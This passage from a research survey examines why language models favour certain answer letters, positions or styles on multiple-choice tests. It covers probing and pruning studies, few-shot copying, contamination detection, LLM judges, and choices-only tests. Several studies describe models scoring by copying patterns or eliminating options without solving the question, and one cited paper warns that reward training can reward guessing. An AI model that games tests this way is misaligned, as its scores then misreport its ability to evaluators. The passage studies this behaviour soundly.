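Some researchers have looked for these steps inside the network, at first mainly in attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes a 2023 study that found "correct letter heads" in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend to the label of the chosen option and raise the probability of that letter based on its position in the label order. They worked less consistently with symbols other than A to D.

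Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also examined earlier points in the prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B 2,365 easy ARC questions, along with a task that needs no knowledge, in which the prompt states that an object is white and then asks for its colour. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a model's internal activity. As soon as the model had processed the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose.

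To test whether this early signal represented a letter or a position in the list, Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random and left the option texts in order. Right after the last option, the probe could still identify the winning position but not the winning letter. The letter became readable only in the last few tokens before the answer. They also copied the relevant activity from one prompt into another with the letters or contents swapped. Copying it right after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, but copying it at the final token before the letter had a large effect.

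Both models thus seem to choose an option first and then look up its letter. Position bias could arise while the model compares options, and label bias while it looks up the letter. Wong and colleagues measured neither bias, so this is a guess. Their two models also represented labels differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, the internal activity at a label mostly followed its place in the list, while in Qwen3-8B it also depended on alphabetical order.

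In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li found that changing only the option symbols, for example from A–D to i–iv, could change accuracy by about 10%. They traced the effect to a small set of attention heads.

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, found the strongest signs of bias in the last layers. On ARC's Challenge set, Llama-3-8B picked D too often and Bloomz-7B picked A too often, especially in their wrong answers. The researchers reordered each question's options and recorded the model's internal activity for each order. They subtracted the average activity behind right answers from the average behind wrong ones, then averaged the result over 32 questions. Because only the order of the options changes, the difference should mainly reflect the effect of order. In Llama-3, this difference was largest near the output.

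Size alone is weak evidence, because activity in these networks tends to grow from layer to layer anyway. Choi and colleagues therefore also tried removing the bias. The final matrix of a model turns its internal state into a probability for each token. They found the rows of this matrix that interacted most strongly with the difference and set them to zero: 32 rows in Llama-3 and Mistral-7B, and 128 in Bloomz. They measured bias by the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters divided by its mean. These are the results on the Challenge set:

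| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative deviation before | Relative deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 56.7% | 0.562 | 0.434 |
| Bloomz-7B | 43.9% | 46.8% | 0.461 | 0.352 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 0.156 | 0.157 |

Pruning reduced the bias of Llama-3 and Bloomz by about a quarter but had no effect on Mistral's, which was much smaller to begin with. A difference computed on one set of questions also worked on others. When Llama-3 was tested on CommonsenseQA, the difference computed on ARC reduced the mismatch between the letters picked and the correct letters by 36%, compared with 22% for the difference computed on CommonsenseQA itself. This suggests that the bias does not depend on the subject. But most of it remained after pruning, so the final matrix is at best one of the places where it acts. Comparing right with wrong answers may also pick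 up other things that accompany errors, such as low confidence.

### Copying from the examples

Few-shot examples can create a preference that a model does not otherwise have. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) demonstrated this with NonsenseQA, a test of 1,000 questions, each made of five to twenty random words and followed by four options of one to six random words. The correct option is chosen at random, with each letter correct equally often, so a model should score about 25%. The few-shot examples come from a separate set of 100 such questions.

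Nowak and colleagues gave the test to 13 open models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five examples and told the model to think step by step and end with a letter. They then ran the answer-moving test, but moved the correct answer in the examples as well as in the test question. When the correct answer to the test question was at C, it was also at C in all five examples. A model that copied the letter from the examples would therefore be right every time.

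These are the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4 | 92.4 | 97.3 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2 | 92.9 | 99.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 89.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1 | 72.8 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.8 | 66.2 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.2 | 57.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 43.3 | 84.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.6 | 34.4 | 84.7 |
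| Qwen3-30B | 54.1 | 32.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 46.4 | 65.4 |
| Phi-4 | 50.3 | 33.6 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4 | 33.4 | 62.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 40.3 | 30.1 | 49.5 |

A fixed preference for a letter cannot produce these averages. A model that always answered A would score 100% in the run where every correct answer is A and 0% in the other three, for an average of 25%. An average clearly above 25% must come from the examples.

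Nowak and colleagues also write that all models scored around 25% with the correct answers in their original random positions. However, the original-order column in their results table shows much higher scores, such as 96.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. The table's averages are correct only if there were four runs in total, including that column, so the column is probably mislabelled and shows one of the runs in which the correct answers were moved.

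The researchers divide the models into three types:

- Explicit copiers mention the examples in their reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refers to the answers of the earlier questions and bases its own answer on them.
- Implicit copiers score well above chance without mentioning the examples' answers. Qwen3-8B is the model case, with an average of 66.7%.
- The remaining models pick up the pattern only now and then. Gemma-3-27B, from Google, averaged 44.4% and exceeded 60% in its best run.

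The boundary between the last two types is loose. Nowak and colleagues describe implicit copiers as consistently above 50%, yet Qwen3-8B fell to 43.3% in one run. The ability to copy also does not simply grow with model size, since Gemma-3-27B did worse than Gemma-3-12B.

Copying is a reasonable strategy on NonsenseQA, where the examples are the only source of information, but it can also raise scores on real questions. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 63.9% on CommonsenseQA in the original order and averaged 88.9% when the researchers moved the correct answers in both the examples and the test questions. On GPQA, where they moved the answers only in the test questions, its score fell from 39.5% to an average of 35.9%. The two tests also differ in difficulty, but copying would produce this contrast. A test that moves the correct answers in the examples as well as the questions therefore measures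 copying together with any preference for a letter.

The option letters were only part of the pattern. Nowak and colleagues found that having a model write out the option's text reduced copying more than replacing the letters with dashes did. With both changes, GPT-OSS-20B still averaged 54%.

Few-shot examples in a normal test rarely all have the same correct letter, so the pattern there is much weaker. NonsenseQA supports, but does not prove, Li and colleagues' suspicion that an uneven mix of correct letters in the examples increased DeepSeek-V3.2's spread. Copying letters from examples cannot explain the biases that Zheng and colleagues and others measured without any examples.

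### Test questions in the training data

A model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, link contamination to answer bias, their term for a model's ability to pick the correct option without seeing the question. This is different from a preference for a particular letter.

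When 17 open models were given only the options from six sets of questions, many scored well above chance. Shuffling the options barely changed the results (the average on ARC's Challenge set went from 38.37% to 38.19%), so the high scores did not come from a lucky match between the models' favourite letters and the correct ones. On MMLU, Qwen2-72B's score fell from 48.8% to 35.3% when each correct option was kept but its distractors were replaced with wrong options from other questions. The model apparently favoured some correct answers by themselves, but it also depended on the original combination of options.

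This made Cao and colleagues suspect that models had memorised test questions. To check, they deliberately trained models on increasing numbers of test questions and measured how well the models then did when given only the answer options. The correlation between the number of questions in training and the score was above 0.9 on each of three tests. They also trained Llama 2 7B on 15 of 30 MMLU subjects. Its score without the questions rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the other 15. Most of the gain was specific to the questions it had seen, but the smaller rise on the other subjects suggests that the model also learned something general about what correct options look like.

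Their detector, OPD, uses this to test single questions. It shuffles the options four times, shows the model only the options each time, and flags the question as contaminated if the model picks the correct one at least a set number of times. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 questions from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best continuation of a text, and then tried OPD on a mix of these and 5,000 MMLU questions they had not used for training. With a threshold of two correct picks, OPD found 84.7% of the contaminated questions, and 76.4% of the questions it flagged were contaminated. With a threshold of four, it found 58.3%, and 92.1% of the questions it flagged were contaminated.

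The low threshold produces many false alarms because blind guessing gets at least two out of four right on about 26% of questions. A more serious weakness is that all of the contaminated questions came from HellaSwag and all of the clean ones from MMLU, so some of OPD's success may reflect differences between the two tests. Clean HellaSwag questions would have been a better comparison. The detector would also be triggered by a correct option that is easy to guess for reasons other than contamination.

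Contamination is a weak explanation for letter and position preferences. A model that had memorized "the answer is C" would have done worse after the options were shuffled, and these models did not. They seem to have memorized the option's text and chosen it in its new position. Contamination can even hide a letter preference, because a model that has memorized answers guesses less often.

### Why model families differ

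Post-training, the training that follows the initial stage, has the best experimental support as a source of differences between models. Zheng and colleagues found that chat training lowered the standard deviation of recalls on MMLU from 23.0 to 13.5 points for Llama 2 7B, but raised it from 7.5 to 14.3 for the 13B model and from 4.1 to 12.8 for the 70B model. In the symbol-binding experiment, fine-tuning also changed which letter Llama 2 7B preferred. After training on letters alone, the model did best when the correct answers were at A, while two of the other training objectives shifted its best results to C or D. Post-training can therefore change both the strength and the direction of the bias, but these experiments do not identify which part of a developer's post-training makes its models favour a particular letter or position.

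The training data is a more obvious possible cause, because some letters may be correct more often in the exam questions it contains. But models trained on the same data can favour different letters, so the data cannot be the only cause. Zheng and colleagues speculate that its effect depends on the order in which it is used in training, the size of the model and the training settings. Choi and colleagues suggest that models might also learn human preferences from what people write, since people tend to prefer the first option in written surveys and the last in spoken ones. Neither group tested its idea by changing the training data.

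The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also matter. Many tokenizers have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it, and Choi and colleagues had to add the model's scores for the two before comparing letters. Two model families could therefore differ in their letter preferences partly because their tokenizers split the same prompt differently. This is conjecture, and testing it would require training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers and comparing their preferences.

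## Do models prefer options for their length, wording or style?

A preference for length or wording is harder to test than one for letter or position, because rewriting an option can change its meaning, while relabeling or moving it leaves the text the same. Counting how often a model picks the longest option isn't enough to show a preference for length. If the test makers added qualifications to the correct answers to make them strictly true, the longest option will often be right, and a model that knows the subject will often pick it.

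An evaluator can test for length bias by lengthening one option and leaving the others unchanged. In the barometer question, D could change from "temperature" to "the temperature of the surrounding air", which is longer and just as wrong. If a model picks lengthened distractors more often than the short originals over several hundred questions, it favours length, and lengthening the correct option instead should raise its score. The same design works for tone and detail, although adding a word such as "always" can make a correct option false. Uncorrected cloze scoring is unsuitable for this test because it penalizes long options.

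Developers also use language models as judges that read two texts and pick the better one. This is effectively a multiple-choice question with two long options, where style can affect the choice more than it could among four single words. A bias found in a judge may not affect the same model's exam score, because an exam question usually has one correct answer, while the better of two essays is partly a matter of taste. The results below all concern judging texts.

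### Separating order, length and authorship

An evaluator can remove the effect of order by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a judge gives text X a 55% chance of being better on its content, but adds 10 percentage points to whichever text comes first. X gets 65% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, so the verdict depends on the order. The average is 55%, which is the judgement without the order effect. The effect cancels exactly only if both texts gain equally from coming first. Alternatively, the model can score each text separately, which avoids the order effect.

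To test for length bias, an evaluator can pad a text with restatements that add no information and have the model compare the padded version with the original. A model without a length bias would prefer the original or show no preference. When rewriting is impractical, the evaluator can keep only pairs of nearly equal length and check whether the model still prefers a certain kind of text.

A model's preference for its own writing is harder to establish. If a model picks its own text over another model's in 70% of pairs, its text may be better. The evaluator needs an outside measure of quality, such as human judgments. If human graders pick the model's text in 60% of the same pairs, the 10-point difference may be bias.

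When a model prefers its own text and quality can't explain the preference, it may still be favoring machine-written text in general. To check, an evaluator could compare the model's text with texts by other models, some from the same family and some from other developers. Having a third model rewrite both texts in the same style would then help show whether the preference depends on wording or ideas.

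### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, three for each of 45 motivating questions, so a model's preference for its own writing cannot favour either proposal in a pair.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The proposal with the higher score is the correct answer. Baig and colleagues estimated expert accuracy by comparing these answers with the scores of researchers who had not been part of the same discussion. The two agreed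 77% of the time.

The models predicted which proposal in each pair the researcher had scored higher, and gave a probability. They received each pair in both orders, with and without the motivating question, and their average probability determined the answer. The table also shows how much a model's probability changed on average, in percentage points, when the proposals were swapped and when the model answered the same prompt again. The last column leaves out the 40 pairs that contain one of four frequently repeated proposals.

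| Model | Accuracy, 92 pairs | Change after swap | Change after rerun | Accuracy, 52 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 4 | 4 | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 8 | 8 | 52% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 9 | 7 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56% | 20 | 14 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 11 | 5 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 10 | 10 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 9 | 4 | 44% |
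| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52% | 6 | 5 | 47% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 25 | 16 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 7 | 5 | 56% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 11 | 11 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 8 | 6 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48% | 17 | 8 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48% | 11 | 8 | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 12 | 9 | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 46% | 16 | 10 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 10 | 3 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 24 | 19 | 27% |

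Results also change when a model is rerun with the proposals in the same order, so the change after swapping them overstates the effect of order. Fable 5, Kimi K3, Haiku 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 moved no more after a swap than after a rerun. Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.6 Luna moved 9 points more. Opus 4.6 was among the steadiest models on reruns but moved 7 points more after a swap, so order clearly affects it.

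Models from the same developer shifted by somewhat similar amounts when the two proposals were swapped. The probabilities given by the four newest Claude models changed by 4 to 7 points, those of the five older ones by 8 to 11, and those of the two Gemini models by 20 and 24. Part of this difference may arise because a model whose probabilities stay close to 50% can't shift much. The figures give only the size of the shift, so they don't show whether a model favours the first proposal or the second.

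Models whose answers shifted more when the options were swapped tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.46, even though averaging the two orders should cancel most of the direct effect of order. With only 19 models, this correlation is weak evidence, especially since the differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

### How far are the scores from chance?

A judge that tossed a coin would average 50%. On 92 pairs, the standard error of its score is

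√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points

About 95% of coin tossers would score between 40% and 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% is 1.7 standard errors below chance, and Fable 5's 60% is 1.9 above it. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance, but its score is weak evidence because it is near the edge of that range and is the best of 19. If 19 coin tossers took the test independently, the best would average about 59.6% and the worst about 40.4%, which is almost exactly the range of the real scores. The standard deviation of the 19 scores, 5.1 points, is also about what coin tossing would produce. The researchers' own score of 77% is about five standard errors above chance.

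However, the models were probably not guessing. Fable 5's probabilities changed by only 4 points between runs, and a judge with firm preferences unrelated to the researchers' would also score about 50%.

The calculation assumes that the 92 results are independent, which they aren't. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model's view of one proposal can affect ten results at once. In the extreme case, where a model is right on all ten pairs or wrong on all ten, those 40 pairs provide only four independent results, and the standard error becomes

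√(52 × 0.25 + 4 × 10² × 0.25) / 92 = 0.116, or 11.6 percentage points

The real figure probably lies between 5.2 and 11.6 points, which makes the scores from 41% to 60% even less remarkable.

Baig and colleagues therefore also scored the models on the 52 pairs without these four proposals. Haiku 4.5's score fell from 56% to 40%. It had been right on about three quarters of the 40 excluded pairs, so its overall score came largely from how it judged those four proposals. The average over all models fell from 52% to 44%, and 13 of the 19 models scored below 50%.

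Some models scored far below chance on these 52 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 14. Random guessing would give a score at least that far from half, in either direction, about once in 800 attempts, and the chance that at least one of 19 random guessers would do so is about 2%. This is much stronger evidence of below-chance performance than the 41% on the full test, but it isn't conclusive. Some of these pairs share proposals, which makes extreme scores more likely than the calculation assumes. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 keys, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement with that person.

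The gap between the best model and the experts is also narrower on the smaller set. Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, but with only 52 pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

### Bad luck or a stable preference?

A model may score below 50% because of bad luck or because it prefers something that the researchers disliked. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, and swapping the order of the proposals cancels most of the order effect, but neither removes the luck in which pairs the test contains. A model that scores 41% and always gives the same answers will score 41% whenever it is tested on those pairs, so only new pairs can show whether it would also score below 50% elsewhere. The evidence for a stable preference is even stronger if some feature of the proposals predicts the model's choices, and if hiding or changing that feature changes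 those choices.

The two models with the lowest scores on the 52 pairs each fail one of these checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's probabilities moved by 19 points on average between identical runs, so many of its individual verdicts are unsteady. Its score stayed low, at 30%, when Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead of a prediction of the researcher's. Opus 4.6 is much steadier between runs, but the same change of task raised its score from 29% to 40%.

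The prompt had a large effect on other models too. In the main test, the models saw the scoring instructions that the researchers had received. Without those instructions, Fable 5 scored 46% instead of 60%. When the prompt contained examples of the researchers' past scores but no instructions, Opus 5 dropped from 51% to 35%, nearly three standard errors below chance. With the same examples, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 65%. From the models' written explanations, Baig and colleagues concluded that examples often led them to simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A poor rule could push a score below 50%. But the 35% could also be due to chance. Four prompts were tested on each of 19 models, and if all 76 scores came from random guessing, at least one would be that extreme about a third of the time.

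### A preference for answering the question

Baig and colleagues found that many models seem to be misled when both proposals in a pair were written for the same motivating question, as in 18 of the 92 pairs. With that question in the prompt, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on these pairs, and the average was 33%. Fable 5 scored 31%, compared with 69% when the two proposals were written for different questions. Other researchers agreed with the keys on 82% of the same-question pairs, so these pairs were not unusually hard for people.

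This is probably because the models favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the scoring instructions told them not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 classify the explanations that five of the models gave for their choices. On same-question pairs, 42% of the explanations rested mainly on how well a proposal answered the question, compared with 5% on the other pairs. However, a model's explanation may not describe what determined its choice, and Fable 5 may have misclassified some explanations.

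Hiding the question is a better test because it leaves the proposals and the keys unchanged. With the question hidden, 16 of the 19 models did better on the same-question pairs, two did worse and one stayed the same. The five models whose explanations had been studied gained an average of 17 points on these pairs, while their average accuracy on the other pairs did not change. Across all 19 models, average accuracy on the same-question pairs rose to 47%, which is about chance. Hiding the question seems to have removed a misleading cue without making the models better at recognizing what the researchers valued.

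With only 18 pairs, the standard error for a model guessing at random is almost 12 percentage points, so individual models' scores are weak evidence. The agreement among models is stronger evidence, but they all judged the same 18 pairs, and a few unusual pairs could have skewed most of their scores at once. The effect probably does not carry over directly to exam questions, because the option that best answers an exam question is normally the correct one.

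Baig and colleagues also looked for features that correlated with the models' choices across all 92 pairs. In separate prompts, they had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important, more novel and more tractable (easier for a small team to complete). They correlated each model's ratings with its own choices and with the researchers' preferences. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

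| Model | Importance: model's choice | Importance: researchers' choice | Novelty: model's choice | Novelty: researchers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.74 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

All five models tended to choose the proposal they rated as more important, but the researchers preferred that proposal only slightly more often than the other one. The researchers tended to prefer the proposal that the models rated as more novel, but the models' own choices were almost unrelated to novelty. The models could apparently recognize novelty, which the researchers valued, but gave it little weight when predicting the researchers' scores. Both the models and the researchers tended to prefer the less tractable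 proposal, to a similar degree, so tractability doesn't explain why their choices differed.

These correlations don't prove that importance caused the choices. A model that prefers a proposal for some other reason may also rate it as important. Proposals that seem important could also be longer or more confidently written, and Baig and colleagues did not test for length or tone. Separating these explanations would require padding the shorter proposal in each pair, or rewriting both in the same tone, and checking whether the models' choices change.

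## Do models use the options instead of solving the question?

A preference for D or for long options costs a model points on some questions and gains them on others. The options can also help more reliably, because a list that is certain to contain the right answer gives away information about it. Take this question:

> Which whole number x satisfies x³ + x = 2,210?
> A. −13
> B. 31
> C. 13
> D. 130

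Without the options, a solver might notice that 2,210 lies between 12³ (1,728) and 14³ (2,744), try 13, and find that 2,197 + 13 = 2,210. The options offer other routes:

- Elimination: a negative x gives a negative total, which rules out A. The cube of 31 is more than 27,000 and the cube of 130 is more than two million, which rules out B and D. The answer must be 13, and the solver never has to work out 13³.
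- Working backward: the solver puts each option into the equation and stops at the one that fits, without needing any method for finding x.
- Picking the most typical option: −13, 31 and 130 all look like 13 with a changed sign, reversed digits or an added zero. Test makers who invent distractors by altering the correct answer leave this kind of pattern.
- Picking the odd one out: 130 is the only even number. Here this gives the wrong answer, but on other questions it works.

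Elimination and working backward take some mathematics. The last two routes don't even require the question.

### Answering without the question

In a choices-only test, the evaluator deletes the question and has the model pick from the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this test on four open models, using ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than a program that always picks the most common correct letter. Llama 2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote the correct endings in HellaSwag and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

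The researchers checked three explanations. To test for memorization, they kept the question but made all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that remembered the letter could answer. The models did barely better than the baseline or no better at all. This test would miss a model that remembers the text of the correct option, and Cao and colleagues later found that models trained on test questions do remember it. The researchers also showed the models one option at a time. On ARC and MMLU, this gave lower scores than showing all four together, so the models must have been comparing options. For the third test, the models had to guess the missing question and then answer it. In 43 ARC cases, Llama 2 wrote an answerable question and picked the correct option for it. In 42% of those cases, its question had the same meaning as the original.

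Newer models also beat chance. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three tests. These are the choices-only scores for six of them, in per cent, where chance is about 25%:

| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
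| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R (Cohere) | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

GPT-5 had the highest score on ARC, at 55.7%. Reasoning significantly improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, far fewer than when the models could read the question. Giving GPT-5 Mini more room to reason made its reasoning much longer but raised its choices-only score only slightly.

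A model that scores well when shown only the options may still use the question when it has one. On ARC and MMLU, all the models did much better with the question. But on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly, so their scores with the question could have come entirely from the options. When they reasoned before answering, these models also did clearly better with the question.

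One of the researchers sorted 180 pieces of choices-only reasoning on ARC by the strategy the model used. In some, the model used a cue unrelated to the subject, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts about the options, discarded false statements or guessed the question. Guessed questions matched the original 83% of the time when the final answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Written reasoning may not describe what determined the answer, but when the researchers planted duplicated or nonsensical options, these models either mentioned them or changed their answers.

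### Subtracting the letter habit

A model can also beat chance without the question because its favourite letter happens to be correct often. Ovcharov corrects for this in the Ukrainian judges' examination:

excess = choices-only accuracy − Σ (how often the model picks a letter × how often that letter is correct)

Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it picked A 92% of the time, and A was correct 29% of the time. This preference for A would by itself produce a score of 28.7%, only half a point below the model's actual score.

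Ovcharov had already removed the questions that seemed easiest to answer from the options alone. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of all 11,990 questions, in eight random orders, and dropped every question it got right five or more times, plus nine for which it gave too few readable replies. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, which is 26.5 points above the score expected from its letter habits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, which is 24.0 points above. GPT-5.4 was 10.5 points above its expected score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 8.1 points above. The other 14 models were within about three points of theirs.

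The questions had been public since July 2024, so the strongest models might have memorized them. Ovcharov tested this by hiding a distractor and asking for its exact wording, which nobody could work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, but neither did better on those questions in the choices-only test. Knowledge of the law is a more likely explanation for the choices-only results, because many of the options are complete legal statements, and a model with legal knowledge can identify some as false.

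The same test on Swiss law exam questions supports this explanation. The options are references such as "i and iii", which point to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance.

### Options before, after or never

Choices-only tests show what a model can get from the options alone. In *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) varied when models received the options to find out how much the options add when a model also has the question. The version presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, covers 27 models with up to about 72 billion parameters and 15 sets of questions, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and several mathematics tests.

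In one condition, the model received the options with the question and then reasoned. In another, it reasoned and answered without receiving any options. In a third, it first answered freely and then had to match its answer to an option. Models trained for long reasoning could reason again at that point, while the others had to give a letter immediately.

All models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher with the options available from the start than without any, and the gap was larger for the reasoning models. Some small models did worse with options, apparently because convincing distractors misled them.

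Guessing explains part of such a gap. A model that answers 40% of four-option questions correctly without seeing the options would score 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 55% by guessing at random on the rest. Raman and colleagues adjusted for this, and the reasoning models still tended to do better with the options. Most of the best reasoning models they tested had a larger remaining gap than any model without reasoning training.

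The options can also help a model correct small slips. A model that calculates 13.2 will choose 13 from the list. Such corrections accounted for 86% of the cases in which Gemma 3 12B was right with options and wrong without them, but only about 23% of these cases among the reasoning models.

Some of the gap could come from marking, because a program checked the free answers and could reject a correct one in an unexpected form. Raman and colleagues also showed models the options after they had answered freely, and counted a question as correct if either the free answer or the option the model matched to it was right. Even with this generous marking, the three largest models without reasoning training scored higher when they had the options from the start. Qwen3 models that had to match their answers without further reasoning showed the same effect by a wider margin. Having the options during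 the reasoning therefore seems to help, as it would if models eliminated options or worked backward from them.

Training is one possible cause. Guo, Ge and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that rewarding a model for correct final answers on multiple-choice questions can also reward guessing and simple elimination. Raman and colleagues did not test whether this had happened to their models.

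### Which models gain most?

Two other experiments found that weaker models gained the most from seeing options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared both formats on 850 pairs of answers about one day's news. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70 to 71% without. The gap was 22 points for GPT-4o mini, 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. Language models marked the free answers by meaning, so unusual wording is less likely to explain the gap.

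Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, kept the options but made elimination harder. They pooled the options from several questions about the same text and had the model assign one to each question. With five four-option questions, a model has to choose from 20 options, many of them plausible. They call the resulting drop in accuracy the "elimination credit". On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%.

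When the researchers replaced the distractors with correct answers from unrelated groups of questions, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as on the ordinary test, so the longer list was not itself the problem. But the term "elimination credit" is slightly too strong. A model that knows a subject imperfectly will make more mistakes with more plausible distractors, whether or not it had been ruling options out.

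The results are compatible if the options help a model only when it has room to improve and is able to use them. A weak model has more wrong answers to correct, and on a reading or news question it may recognize an answer that it couldn't produce. On a hard mathematics question, it may be unable even to check the options, while a stronger model can. Eltahir and colleagues also switched thinking off where possible, which removed most of the opportunity to work backward from the options.

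### Harder distractors and misleading mistakes

The 2026 version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* concludes that harder distractors do not reliably reduce the gain models get from seeing the options. They should reduce it if the gain comes from ruling out weak distractors. One reason to expect the paper's result is that models can also work backward by testing each option in the equation, and 13 satisfies it however plausible the other numbers look.

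Replacing distractors can also create new patterns. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in 197 questions with correct answers to other questions, so every option was real law. Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. The model now tended to avoid the correct option, which means it could still distinguish that option from the others without seeing the question.

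Raman and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in choices-only tests. Most models beat chance on tests written as multiple choice, but often fell below it on mathematics and programming questions that originally had no options. For most of those questions, the distractors were other models' wrong answers, which probably appealed to the models being tested.

The conference version also reports that the wrong option a model picks often does not reflect the mistake it made. In the example above, a model might calculate 33, not find it among the options, and choose 31 because it is the nearest number. Someone who saw only that choice might conclude that the model had calculated 13 and reversed the digits.

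### When the correct option is missing

Elimination depends on a guarantee that one of the proposed answers is right. To remove that guarantee, evaluators replace the correct option with "none of the above", which becomes the correct choice. A model that solves the problem should select it because the solution is not listed, while a model that picks the least bad option will tend to choose a distractor.

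*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) tested this on questions from MMLU and a medical test, using only those on which the models' answers were stable. Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, no model chose "none of the above" more than 48.5% of the time. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), fine-tuning raised accuracy on such questions to 57.7%, still well below accuracy on ordinary ones.

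Raman and colleagues replaced the correct option in some questions and a distractor in the rest, so a model could not score well by always picking "none". The table shows how often several models picked it, in per cent:

| Model | When "none" was correct | When "none" was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44 | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 10 |
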